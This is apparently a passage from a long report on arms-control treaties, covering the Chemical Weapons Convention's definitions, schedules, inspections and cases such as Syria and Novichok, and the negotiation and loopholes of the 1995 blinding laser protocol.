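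Article II then has to say what a chemical weapon is, and a list of poisons would not do. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and killed soldiers at Ypres. The drafters therefore wrote what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon, and so is every precursor (an ingredient from which someone could make one), unless two conditions hold:

- The owner intends it for a purpose the convention permits, such as industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, or law enforcement.
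- The type and quantity fit that purpose.

The second condition gives investigators something to measure. A hospital might have a use for a few milligrams of a nerve agent but not for a tonne of it. Munitions and equipment designed specifically to spread poison count separately as chemical weapons.

This definition names no specific chemicals, so it covers those invented after 1993. It also covers chlorine, which is not on any of the convention's lists. Its weakness is that inspectors cannot observe intent. An inspector who finds a tank of chlorine at a waterworks cannot tell from it whether the government plans to fill bombs with the chemical.

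The definition of a chemical weapon depends heavily on purpose, as tear gas shows. Police may use it against a riot, but Article I forbids its use as a method of warfare. One reason for this strict rule is that soldiers under a gas attack cannot easily tell which gas it is and may respond with something worse.

### The schedules

Nobody could monitor every toxic chemical, so the convention adds three lists, called schedules, of the chemicals that most need watching. The schedules determine what companies must report and where inspectors go, but they do not limit which chemicals the ban covers.

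| Category | Examples | When a site must be declared | When it is open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and close precursors with little or no civilian use | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | Almost any production; laboratories making under 100 grams a year for research or medicine are exempt | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2: chemicals with limited civilian use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes | 1 tonne a year for most precursors; 100 kilograms or 1 kilogram for the more toxic entries | 10 tonnes for most precursors; 1 tonne or 10 kilograms for the more toxic entries |
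| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes a year |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many plastics ingredients and pesticides | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes a year |

A member may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medicine or protection. The last row of the table is included because a plant that makes ordinary pesticides may have equipment that could make nerve agents. Inspectors visit such plants because of what they could make, regardless of what they are making at the time.

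The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague runs the system. Each government sets up a national authority, which collects the figures from companies and sends them to the OPCW. Governments must also make it a crime under their own laws to do what the convention prohibits.

### Thiodiglycol, from ink to mustard gas

Thiodiglycol is a liquid that manufacturers have used in ballpoint ink and textile printing. A single chemical step turns it into mustard gas, and Iraq imported large amounts of it during the 1980s.

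Suppose a firm in a member state uses 15 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year to make ink. Its stock is not a chemical weapon, because ink-making is a permitted purpose and 15 tonnes is a reasonable amount for a large ink business. If an army bought the same stock to make mustard gas, it would be a chemical weapon from that moment, before anyone had made any gas.

The firm uses more than 1 tonne, so each year it must tell its national authority how much it used, what for, and how much it expects to use the next year. Sites that use more than 10 tonnes are open to inspection. A team from the OPCW can arrive on 48 hours' notice and stay for up to four days. The inspectors compare purchases, consumption and stock with the declared figures, and look for signs that thiodiglycol has gone elsewhere. They may take samples to check that the plant is not making mustard gas itself.

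The firm may export the liquid only to buyers in other member states, because a ban on selling Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members took effect in 2000. But the finished ink may be entirely exempt from the rules, since members agreed not to require declarations for mixtures that contain 30 percent or less of such a chemical.

Suppose a government wants mustard gas and splits its purchases among ten small workshops, each using 900 kilograms. Together they hold nine tonnes, but none reaches the threshold, so nobody has to declare them and they face no routine inspections. The government has still broken the convention, because the ban has no minimum quantity. The chemical rules are not designed to account for each batch, as NPT safeguards are for nuclear material, and declared exports of a chemical often don't match the imports that the buyer's government declares.

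### Why companies helped to design the inspections

Chemical companies had obvious reasons to oppose these requirements, since a competitor could learn a great deal from a recipe, a customer list or the temperature of a reactor. Yet the main trade associations in the United States and Europe advised the negotiators for years, and companies opened their plants for trial inspections before there was a treaty.

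Chemical companies expected some kind of inspection and preferred to help write the rules. Sales to Iraq had embarrassed the industry. Firms in countries that stayed out of the convention would also lose customers in countries that joined. In 1997 the American chemical industry's association warned senators that failure to ratify could cost its members around $600 million a year in exports. Complying would cost most firms little, because they would only have to fill in forms.

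Their influence shows in how the treaty is verified. Schedule 3 producers report output in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes. A Schedule 2 site normally has its own agreement with the OPCW that sets in advance what inspectors will see. When inspectors analyse a sample on site, they can run their instruments in a mode that shows only matches with a library of relevant chemicals, so they can check for sarin without learning how the company makes its products. Inspectors of AI data centres would need a comparable way to check one fact without seeing the rest.

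The OPCW's *Twenty Seventh Annual Meeting of the Confidentiality Commission* (2025) describes the aim as disclosing enough to show compliance while protecting information governments consider sensitive. The commission settles disputes over leaks.

However, routine inspections reach only about one in twenty eligible industrial sites each year. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to these inspections, and in November 2026 Britain welcomed a return to 241 a year, according to the British Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Inspectors visit riskier sites more often. A company that diverted chemicals would face a real but modest chance of discovery.

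### Challenge inspection

The convention allows challenge inspections of undeclared sites. Any member may request one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

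The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. It can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, though they can watch the traffic leaving it in the meantime. The inspection lasts at most 84 hours. Throughout, the state may use "managed access", a set of techniques that British officials tested at their own military bases. It may cover equipment, log off computers, remove unrelated papers, or let inspectors into only a few rooms, which they choose at random.

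No member has ever asked for a challenge inspection, although the United States has accused several members of violations in its annual reports. One explanation is that the accuser takes most of the risk. It has to name a place, which may show the other side how good its intelligence is. A government with five days' warning can move a small laboratory, and an inspection that finds nothing will look like an acquittal. The accused can also demand an inspection in return. If the Council decides that the request was an abuse, it may make the accuser pay for the inspection.

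Governments have also found less confrontational methods. They can question each other through the OPCW or invite its experts to investigate an attack on their own territory. No government has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years, so the first request would be a far more hostile act than the drafters intended.

Wasil and colleagues count the OPCW's power to make challenge inspections among the reasons for its effectiveness. This gives too much credit to a procedure that nobody has used. It may deter some cheating at large fixed sites, which are hard to empty in five days, though nobody can observe this. Syria cheated on a large scale, and no government requested a challenge inspection.

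### What members destroyed

The convention has 193 members. Israel has signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. This is an excellent result by the membership test, because nearly every state that had admitted to owning chemical weapons joined.

Eight members declared stocks: the United States, Russia, India, South Korea, Albania, Libya, Iraq and Syria. Together they had about 72,300 tonnes of chemical agents, of which Russia held some 40,000 and the United States nearly 28,000. Destroying them took much longer than the ten years the convention allowed. Russia finished in 2017, with money from the United States and other countries. The United States finished on 7 July 2023, after spending around $40 billion. Fourteen members had declared 97 chemical weapons plants, and by then they had destroyed each one or converted it to peaceful use, with inspectors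 checking.

The United States and Russia might have destroyed some of their chemical weapons without the Convention. Congress had already ordered the destruction of the older American weapons, and Russia could hardly afford to maintain its own. But the United States stopped making its newer weapons in 1990 as it neared an agreement with Moscow, and without a ban it would probably have kept some of them.

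India and South Korea are better evidence that the convention had an effect. India told Pakistan in 1992 that it had no chemical weapons, but after joining the convention it declared more than a thousand tonnes and destroyed all of it by 2009. South Korea, which has never publicly discussed its stock, gave it up while facing a North Korean arsenal that it believed to be several times larger. American protection made South Korea's decision easier. Still, both governments had an armed rival and destroyed weapons they already had while inspectors watched. Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Seabed Treaty has a comparable case.

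### Syria under Assad

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin struck Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs, and killed as many as 1,400 people. The United States threatened air strikes. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead, and President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention within weeks. It joined to ward off the strikes, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

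Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Foreign ships carried them out of the country in 2014, during its civil war, and several states destroyed them. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), OPCW staff also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria had declared.

From 2014 on, inspectors found gaps in Syria's list and grouped them into 26 outstanding issues. By May 2026 they had resolved only seven. The other 19 involved large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that Syria might never have declared.

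Meanwhile the attacks continued. Government forces dropped chlorine, which Syria could buy freely, and in April 2017 they killed about 90 people with sarin in the town of Khan Shaykhun. The Islamic State, a jihadist group that held part of the country, also used chemical weapons.

The United Nations and the OPCW set up a joint team in 2015 to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia vetoed the team's renewal in 2017, after the team blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. The OPCW's members then voted to give the organisation its own investigators. In 2020 the investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on Latamenah, a village in the north-west, in March 2017. The Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it had used. When Syria did nothing, the members suspended its voting rights in April 2021, by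 87 votes to 15 with 34 abstentions, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. They had never imposed this penalty before, according to Newsday (2026).

Losing its vote in The Hague was a small penalty for a Syrian government at war. The United States also bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018, outside the convention's procedures. Wasil and colleagues blame Russia's vetoes and the OPCW's lack of enforcement powers for the failure to hold anyone to account.

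The disarmament of 2014 was incomplete but still had an effect. No later chemical attack killed as many people as the one on Ghouta, and most used chlorine, which is much less lethal than sarin. The threat of air strikes may partly explain this difference.

### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors in. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now had information about more than 100 others. Its teams began visiting them in March 2025.

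The work was slow and dangerous. At one site, buried barrels contained traces of two chemical warfare agents. At another, near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them, and the army opened an investigation. War in the region forced the OPCW's staff to leave Syria in March 2026.

Inspectors returned to Syria and in May found chemical weapons remnants they had suspected for years were there. Syria reported 54 aerial bombs, 25 surface-to-surface munitions and materials for making sarin (Karabacak and Demir, 2026, *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*). The bombs resembled those used in the attack on Latamenah, and the other munitions resembled the rockets that hit Ghouta. The authorities detained 18 people, including senior officers and former weapons scientists.

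Syria declared the finds in June, including another production facility. In July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal from 67 members, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Syrian Network for Human Rights (SNHR) stresses that the decision did not close the case or accept the declaration as complete. In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions verifiably destroyed since 2014. At a Security Council meeting, the American delegate described the bombs as empty (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

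Sabrina Dallafior, the OPCW's new director-general, told members in November that a team had identified equipment early that month that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons. By then, Asharq Al-Awsat reports, Syria had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents. In Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026), Syria's ambassador to the OPCW says he does not expect to ever have a fully accurate declaration.

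Russia's delegate told the Security Council in September that the OPCW had dragged the case out for political reasons. The finds make that hard to believe, since many of the open questions concerned the kinds of weapons that were found. They also show the limits of inspection, because the inspectors knew for a decade that Syria's account was inconsistent but found the missing bombs only when a new government gave them access. Similarly, in Libya, the government that replaced Gaddafi in 2011 revealed mustard gas that he had never declared.

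### Novichok and tear gas

In March 2018 someone smeared a nerve agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in the English city of Salisbury. He and his daughter survived. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after spraying herself from a perfume bottle that contained the poison. The agent was a Novichok, one of a family of chemicals that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. None of the convention's schedules listed it, but the general purpose criterion still prohibited its use as a weapon.

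Britain asked the OPCW to test samples. Its laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had used it, which Britain had not asked them to determine. Britain blamed the Russian state, Russia denied it, and more than twenty countries expelled over 150 Russian officials. In 2019 the convention's members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists. The next year someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent in his blood that resembled the new entries but was not among them. Within months of the change taking effect, the lists were again incomplete, and the general ban again covered the unlisted agent.

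Navalny recovered but died in a Russian prison in 2024. Britain considers it highly likely that Russia killed him with epibatidine, a toxin found in South American frogs. Russia rejects this accusation too.

In Ukraine the allegations mostly concern tear gas, which Russian drones are said to drop into trenches to drive soldiers into the open. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons there. At the time, Wasil and colleagues report, the OPCW considered the evidence from both sides "insufficiently substantiated". Its experts have since found a riot control agent in samples from the front. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, which blamed Russia. The British government says OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods were sound, and it wants the OPCW to identify the culprits itself, as it did in Syria.

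The members' main collective response has been to keep Russia off the Executive Council. Russia lost its seat in 2023, when it got 65 of the 66 votes it needed, and got only 51 in 2025, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW executive council election not above board*. Russia calls its exclusion political and points out, in TASS's *OPCW struck by political segregation*, that it has the largest chemical industry in its region and 37 percent of the inspected plants there. The rules give this argument some support, because they reserve part of each region's seats for the states with the most important chemical industries. But the exclusion has not ended the reports of gas use in Ukraine.

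Britain has also asked Sudan to investigate reports that chemical weapons are being used in its civil war. Fernando Arias, Dallafior's predecessor, said in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) that the growing number of allegations worldwide was "of great concern".

### Banning misuse while the ingredients stay on sale

No government could have agreed to ban chlorine or thiodiglycol, because both have ordinary commercial uses. The convention allows ordinary trade in such chemicals and prohibits them only when they are intended for chemical weapons. Its record suggests that this approach works much better against some kinds of misuse than others.

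The convention works best against arsenals. An army that wants to fight with gas needs shells, filling stations, storage bunkers and trained troops, which are hard to mistake for anything civilian. The evidence that inspectors recovered in Syria, for example, included bombs and rockets, which no factory could claim were for civilian use. The chemicals themselves are hard to distinguish from civilian supplies, but industry inspections make it risky to take them from a declared plant. A government that wants to cheat therefore has to set up a separate supply and keep it secret for years.

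The inspections do almost nothing against small quantities of poison or chemicals too common to track. The poison used in Salisbury fitted in a perfume bottle. A cult or an intelligence service can stay below every threshold in the table, leaving only criminal law and good detective work as protection. Syria surrendered 1,300 tonnes of its declared stock and continued to attack towns with chlorine, which is widely used to disinfect water.

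Banning purposes also makes violations harder to prove. Inspectors who find an undeclared sarin bomb do not need to prove intent, but with chlorine or tear gas they must show who used it and why, usually after a battle and without access to the attacker's records. The 1972 ban on biological weapons also relies on purpose, and it has no inspectors.

Syria and Russia have denied using chemical weapons, and neither has claimed a right to use them. These denials are some evidence that the norm still has force, because a government that saw nothing shameful in using gas would have no reason to lie about it. But denials also delay any penalty. Syria's vote was not suspended until four years after the attacks on Latamenah.

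## The blinding laser protocol (1995)

The blinding laser protocol forbids the use and transfer of a weapon that several armies were developing in 1995 but hardly any had deployed. Its four articles fit on half a page and include no inspectors, lists of controlled goods or complaints procedure. The United States opposed a ban in January of that year but had cancelled its own laser by October.

### How a laser blinds

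Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later used them to guide bombs and missiles. The eye is the organ most vulnerable to lasers because the cornea and lens focus visible and near-infrared light on a small point of the retina. According to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), this makes the beam about 100,000 times more intense. The beam burns the retina or bursts its blood vessels in less time than a blink, and no treatment can reverse the damage. Binoculars gather more light and make the injury worse. Goggles can block a known wavelength, but a laser can fire at several.

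### From Sweden's proposal to Vienna

Sweden first proposed a ban in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). It tried again in 1986, with Switzerland, at an international Red Cross conference. Their draft resolution would have declared it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Doswald-Beck, a lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), recalls that a few interested states opposed it and most others thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care when developing new weapons.

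The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Doctors and engineers studied what battlefield lasers would do to the eye, and psychiatrists and surgeons compared blindness with other war injuries. At the last meeting, in April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law in a personal capacity. They disagreed about whether existing rules already prohibited blinding, but a large majority wanted a specific ban, preferably as a new protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

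A campaign against landmines created the opportunity for a laser protocol. In 1993 France asked for a conference to review the CCW, mainly so that governments could tighten its rules on mines. Sweden successfully lobbied for the mandate to allow other protocols, and in August 1994 it proposed a ban on using lasers against people with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging their eyesight. The ICRC's version was broader and began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited". Several governments were uncomfortable with that wording because it covered every blinding weapon, not just lasers. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

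### Superfluous injury and the St Petersburg Declaration

The humanitarian case for the ban on blinding lasers rested on a principle from 1868, when a military commission in St Petersburg banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams. The preamble to its declaration, reproduced in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), gives the reasoning. The only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling enemy soldiers is enough to achieve it. A weapon goes beyond that aim if it "uselessly" aggravates the suffering of disabled men or makes their death inevitable. An ordinary bullet already disables a soldier, so an explosion inside his body adds pain but no military advantage.

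The Hague rules of 1899 and 1907 made this a general principle. Carnahan and Robertson (1996), in *The Protocol on "Blinding Laser Weapons"*, note that "superfluous injury" and "unnecessary suffering" are two translations of the same French phrase, *maux superflus*.

States banned blinding lasers before any army had deployed them widely. Doswald-Beck goes further and describes the laser protocol as the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that no army had yet used in battle. This is too strong, because the 1899 ban on gas shells also came before their use, and lasers may already have injured people in war. British warships carried a laser for dazzling pilots in the early 1980s. According to Human Rights Watch, American military doctors thought it "highly probable" that lasers had caused eye injuries in the Iran-Iraq war.

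The principle was hard to apply to lasers, which can hit a single person and do not kill. Doswald-Beck found that many officials accepted the need to protect civilians but doubted there were limits on what an army could do to enemy soldiers in combat. In 1988 lawyers for the US Army concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser did not cause unnecessary suffering. They considered blinding more humane than the injuries caused by comparable weapons, and argued that the law had never required weapons to cause only wounds that heal when the war ends.

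Whether the laser is humane depends on whether its victims would otherwise have been killed. Peters notes that conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties. About half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but a soldier blinded by a laser never does. Human Rights Watch added that an army would probably shoot the enemy soldiers it had blinded, in which case the laser would make killing easier rather than replace it.

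The Army lawyers' point about lasting wounds is harder to answer, since shells cripple people for life and are legal. The best reply is that a powerful laser aimed at the eyes normally blinds a person permanently, while a shell may or may not cripple the person it hits.

### The American reversal

At the preparatory meeting in January 1995, the American delegate, Michael Matheson, said the difficulties a ban would cause for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits". On 1 February President Clinton wrote to three members of Congress who supported a ban, saying that talks on lasers might distract governments from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, because the same three members were leading the campaign against landmines.

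By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons without fully fielding one. It sent two types to the Gulf War but did not use them. The system closest to production was the Laser Countermeasures System (LCMS), which was mounted on an M-16 rifle. The Army described it as a device for finding and disabling enemy optical equipment, but acknowledged that it could burn out a retina from 3,000 feet away.

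In the spring a Chinese company, Norinco, advertised a portable laser called the ZM-87 at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its leaflet listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among the laser's main uses. In May Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, many of them unknown to the public. According to Doswald-Beck, the report and the press coverage that followed led the Pentagon to review its policy. On 31 July, 51 members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary William Perry urging a ban on deliberate blinding.

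The Pentagon's next two steps contradicted each other. On 31 August it awarded Lockheed Sanders a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 low-power training units. The contract began a $275 million programme to buy about 2,500 of the weapons at $85,000 to $100,000 each. The next day Perry announced that the Pentagon prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and would support negotiations on a ban.

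Human Rights Watch suspected that Perry had chosen these words to protect existing programmes. The Army read them that way, and a spokesman told the Roanoke Times that its plans for the LCMS had not changed because the system was "not designed to blind individuals". But on 5 October, while American diplomats in Vienna were settling the text of the protocol, Deputy Defense Secretary John White ordered the Army to end the programme. The Pentagon announced the cancellation on 12 October, the day before the conference adopted the protocol.

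Accounts of the spending differ. Arkin describes a $12 million contract for 20 weapons within a $250 million programme, while the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that the Army had already spent $23 million and was due to spend $17 million more. Peters repeats the Human Rights Watch figures and cites an Army letter to support the $275 million.

### Why the Pentagon changed its mind

Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said that blinding was something "many people were uncomfortable with" and for which there were "no ascertainable military requirements". He described both a stigma and a lack of military need, and the two are hard to separate.

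Plenty of evidence suggested that laser weapons were unnecessary. A laser weapon requires a clear line of sight, and smoke or dust weakens the beam. The person firing it often cannot tell whether it has hit anything. American forces already had guided weapons that could destroy a tank from far away. After decades of research, the Army had not worked out tactics for using its lasers.

But these doubts predated 1995, and the Pentagon had kept spending despite them. Some parts of the armed forces wanted the weapon. The Marine Corps ranked a laser fourteenth among the 29 types of equipment it most needed for close combat, and the Army signed its production contract one day before the policy changed.

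Another explanation is that American officers feared for their own troops. The Marines warned that enemy lasers could deny them "the ability to look directly toward the enemy". The ICRC told the Vienna conference that blinding lasers would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The experts in 1991 thought rich countries would keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum that uses the protocol as a model for banning autonomous weapons, argues that this reasoning helped convince armies they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers. The Chinese sales leaflet made the danger more immediate.

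But fear of enemy lasers can also lead a government to build its own. In the 1980s Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger condemned Soviet work on blinding lasers while American companies were developing similar weapons. The Marines wanted their laser as an answer to enemy lasers.

The publicity was new in 1995. The cover of an ICRC brochure published in September 1994 showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. The World Medical Association and an American association of blinded veterans joined the campaign, and members of Congress took it up. Most likely, the publicity forced senior officials to make a decision they had avoided for years, and the weapon's limited usefulness made that decision easy.

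By the first section's test of effect, this is better evidence than the Seabed Treaty, because a government gave up a weapon it had already ordered. But the protocol did not enter into force until 1998, and the United States did not ratify it until 2009. The campaign and the negotiations ended the LCMS before any legal obligation existed.

### What the four articles say

The review conference opened on 25 September 1995 and spent most of its time on landmines, but reached no agreement on them. The German ambassador Wolfgang Hoffmann, who chaired the laser talks, set aside only four half-days for them. The laser protocol's text is in the CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995).

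Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to "unenhanced vision". Both phrases came from Perry's policy. In the negotiations, France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any laser with a second purpose. The United States said that one blinding function was enough to make a weapon illegal, and the ICRC insisted on including this in the text. The ban therefore covers lasers designed to blind as their "sole combat function" or as "one of their combat functions".

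"Unenhanced vision" means the naked eye, or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. The American delegates said they wanted the term to exclude lasers used against optical systems from the ban.

Article 1 also forbids parties to transfer blinding lasers to any state or non-state entity. Austria argued for this because a party might otherwise supply a country outside the protocol. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four states objected that a production ban would require verification and that there was no time to negotiate it, and Hoffmann shared their doubts. A party may therefore develop, produce and stockpile blinding lasers as long as it does not use or transfer them.

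Article 2 caused the most disagreement. The January draft would have forbidden anyone to blind people with a laser as a method of warfare, whatever the laser was for. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face charges of war crimes. Germany replied that governments should worry about the victims instead, but also offered a compromise that would ban orders to blind people. China objected that this would not cover a soldier who acted on his own initiative.

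A few delegations settled the matter in informal talks on the evening of 3 October. Member governments, rather than soldiers, must take "all feasible precautions", including training their forces, to avoid permanently blinding people with unenhanced vision.

Article 3 exempts blinding that is "an incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use. The negotiators added the words "including laser systems used against optical equipment", apparently to get some delegations to accept Article 2.

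Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision. The threshold is visual acuity of less than 20/200 with both eyes, meaning the person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200. A soldier who loses one eye but sees well with the other would not count as blind. Professor Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, explained that the scale measures blurring, as from cataracts, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. Some delegations still wanted a number so they could identify violations, and one of them added that its weapons designers needed it.

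Austria also proposed that parties should consult each other about problems of compliance. India supported the idea, but the conference ran out of time.

### Three devices under the text

Soldiers use dazzlers, lasers that produce temporary glare, to warn drivers who approach a checkpoint or to spoil a gunner's aim. Article 1 doesn't ban lasers designed only to dazzle. But a laser that dazzles at one distance can cause permanent injury at a shorter one. Norinco claimed that the ZM-87 could dazzle people 10 kilometres away and injure the naked eye at 2 to 3 kilometres.

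The ZM-87 falls under the ban because its leaflet advertised injuring eyes. If another company sold an equally powerful laser with a leaflet that mentioned only glare, whether the ban covered it would be open to dispute. Article 2 would still require the army using it to take precautions, such as setting a minimum distance or fitting a sensor that cuts the power when someone is too close.

A rangefinder that blinds by accident is a simpler case. Suppose a tank gunner measures the distance to a bunker and the beam catches a soldier's eyes. The rangefinder is not designed to blind, and Article 3 exempts the injury. In one such accident, a 19-year-old German watching an American tank on manoeuvres from about 25 metres away suffered bleeding in the retina and lost part of his field of vision. Article 2 requires armies to reduce this risk, for example through training or by buying eye-safe rangefinders.

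If the gunner deliberately aims at the soldier's eyes, Article 3 no longer applies, because the blinding is not incidental. Article 1 doesn't apply either, because it bans only weapons designed to blind. The protocol leaves only the government's duty under Article 2 to take precautions. The January draft would have prohibited the act.

The third device is a laser aimed at soldiers who are using binoculars. The beam passes through the lenses without harming them and strikes the retina with greater intensity. A laser aimed at a camera damages its electronic sensor, and any injury to a person nearby is incidental, but binoculars have no sensor. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding a soldier through binoculars is direct and deliberate, so Article 3 cannot excuse it.

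She is right about Article 3, but that does not make the weapon illegal under Article 1. Article 1 covers only lasers designed to blind unenhanced vision, and a person looking through binoculars has enhanced vision. A government could say that its laser was meant only to blind people using binoculars or telescopic sights. This would be harder to argue if the laser could also blind the naked eye a kilometre away, as the LCMS could, but the government could call that a side effect. The general rule against superfluous injury might still prohibit such an attack, although American lawyers had said that rule permitted blinding.

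### Membership, programmes and incidents

About 110 states have joined the protocol, including the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Iran and North Korea have not.

Since the protocol was adopted, no army is known to have deployed a laser weapon openly intended to blind. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) reports that the Pentagon cancelled several programmes after 1995. By 1996, Norinco appeared to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale, though press reports later linked one to a 2003 incident in which North Korea aimed a laser at two American helicopters. A July 1996 American intelligence report obtained by Human Rights Watch stated that Russia led the world in developing blinding lasers.

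Lasers are not known to have blinded large numbers of soldiers in any war since 1995. Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum went further, claiming that nobody had ever produced blinding lasers or used them in armed conflict. The ZM-87 makes the claim about production doubtful. The claim about use conflicts with the organisation's own 1995 report on the Iran-Iraq war, and with a CIA account that attributes more than 4,000 Iranian eye casualties in that war to Iraqi lasers.

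Smaller incidents are common, and their source is often uncertain. In October 1998 a laser apparently injured two members of an American helicopter crew in Bosnia. Ten days later a spokesman said there was no "definitive answer" about where it had come from (DoD, 1998). In the first seven months of 2018, American pilots in the Middle East reported more than 350 cases of people pointing lasers at them, none of which caused permanent injury.

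Other cases have involved governments. In 2018 the United States accused China of injuring two American airmen with lasers near China's base in Djibouti, which China denied. In 2023 the Philippines said a Chinese coast guard ship had temporarily blinded some of its sailors with a green laser. In July 2025 Germany accused a Chinese warship of targeting one of its aircraft with a laser, and in November Britain said a Russian spy ship had pointed lasers at its pilots. Even if every accusation is true, the protocol probably did not forbid these acts, because none is known to have caused permanent blindness and the lasers may have been dazzlers or rangefinders.

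Dazzlers have become ordinary equipment. American troops used them at checkpoints in Iraq, and the US Navy has fitted them to destroyers to blind drones' cameras. Several countries are also deploying high-energy lasers that burn through drones or rockets. Israel received one, Iron Beam, at the end of 2025. Such a laser can easily blind anyone in its path, and its reflections are dangerous too. But because its purpose is to destroy equipment, Article 3 exempts any incidental blinding from the ban.

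### Whether the loopholes empty the ban

In 1998 Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch warned that the spread of dazzlers could make the ban "meaningless". The Pentagon was adapting some weapons it had developed before 1995, including the Saber 203, and presenting them as dazzlers. Campaigners in Vienna had similarly complained that exempting lasers used against optical equipment amounted to no regulation at all. The European Parliament welcomed the protocol but regretted its loopholes and the lack of a ban on production.

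An American legal memo suggests that these fears were reasonable. In November 1995, less than a month after the conference, an Army lawyer wrote that states had not agreed that blinding an individual enemy soldier was illegal. He read the protocol as banning only mass blinding. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996, after two members of Congress complained, and wrote that the Pentagon had "no intent to spend money developing weapons we are prohibited from using".

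Doswald-Beck replies to the critics that governments have followed the protocol's purpose rather than its wording. Her best evidence is that the Pentagon cancelled the LCMS even though the Army had a plausible argument that the weapon was legal, because it was meant for use against optics. Perry's letter also supports her view, since the protocol does not prohibit development.

The record since then supports her more than the critics. If the loopholes had made the ban ineffective, armies would have used them to deploy lasers that blind soldiers looking through binoculars, but there is no public evidence that any army has done so. Stigma is only one possible reason. In *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*, Goldblat values the protocol highly but accepts that blinding lasers have limited military use. A dazzler can stop a driver or spoil a sniper's aim without permanent injury, so an army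 that has dazzlers gives up little by renouncing blinding lasers.

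## Agreements that failed, lapsed or were secretly broken

All five treaties are still in force, which makes them a misleading sample. Because the list leaves out every proposal that was never adopted and every treaty that collapsed, it can't show how often rivals who negotiate over a dangerous technology reach an agreement, or how often such agreements last.

These five treaties were chosen because they succeeded, so they cannot show how common success is. If governments had seriously tried to restrict ten technologies and got these five treaties, their success rate would be one half. If they had tried to restrict a hundred, it would be one in twenty. The five treaties would look the same in both cases.

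The problem affects claims about how likely a new treaty is and why treaties work. If every lasting treaty had inspectors, inspectors would look like the explanation, unless the treaties that collapsed had them too. The problem does not affect the first step of the argument, that states have bound themselves to restrict technologies with no aims of their own, because a single example would be enough to show that. The failures described here are not a random sample either, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate, but they show obstacles that the five surviving treaties avoided or overcame.

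### The balloon declarations of 1899 and 1907

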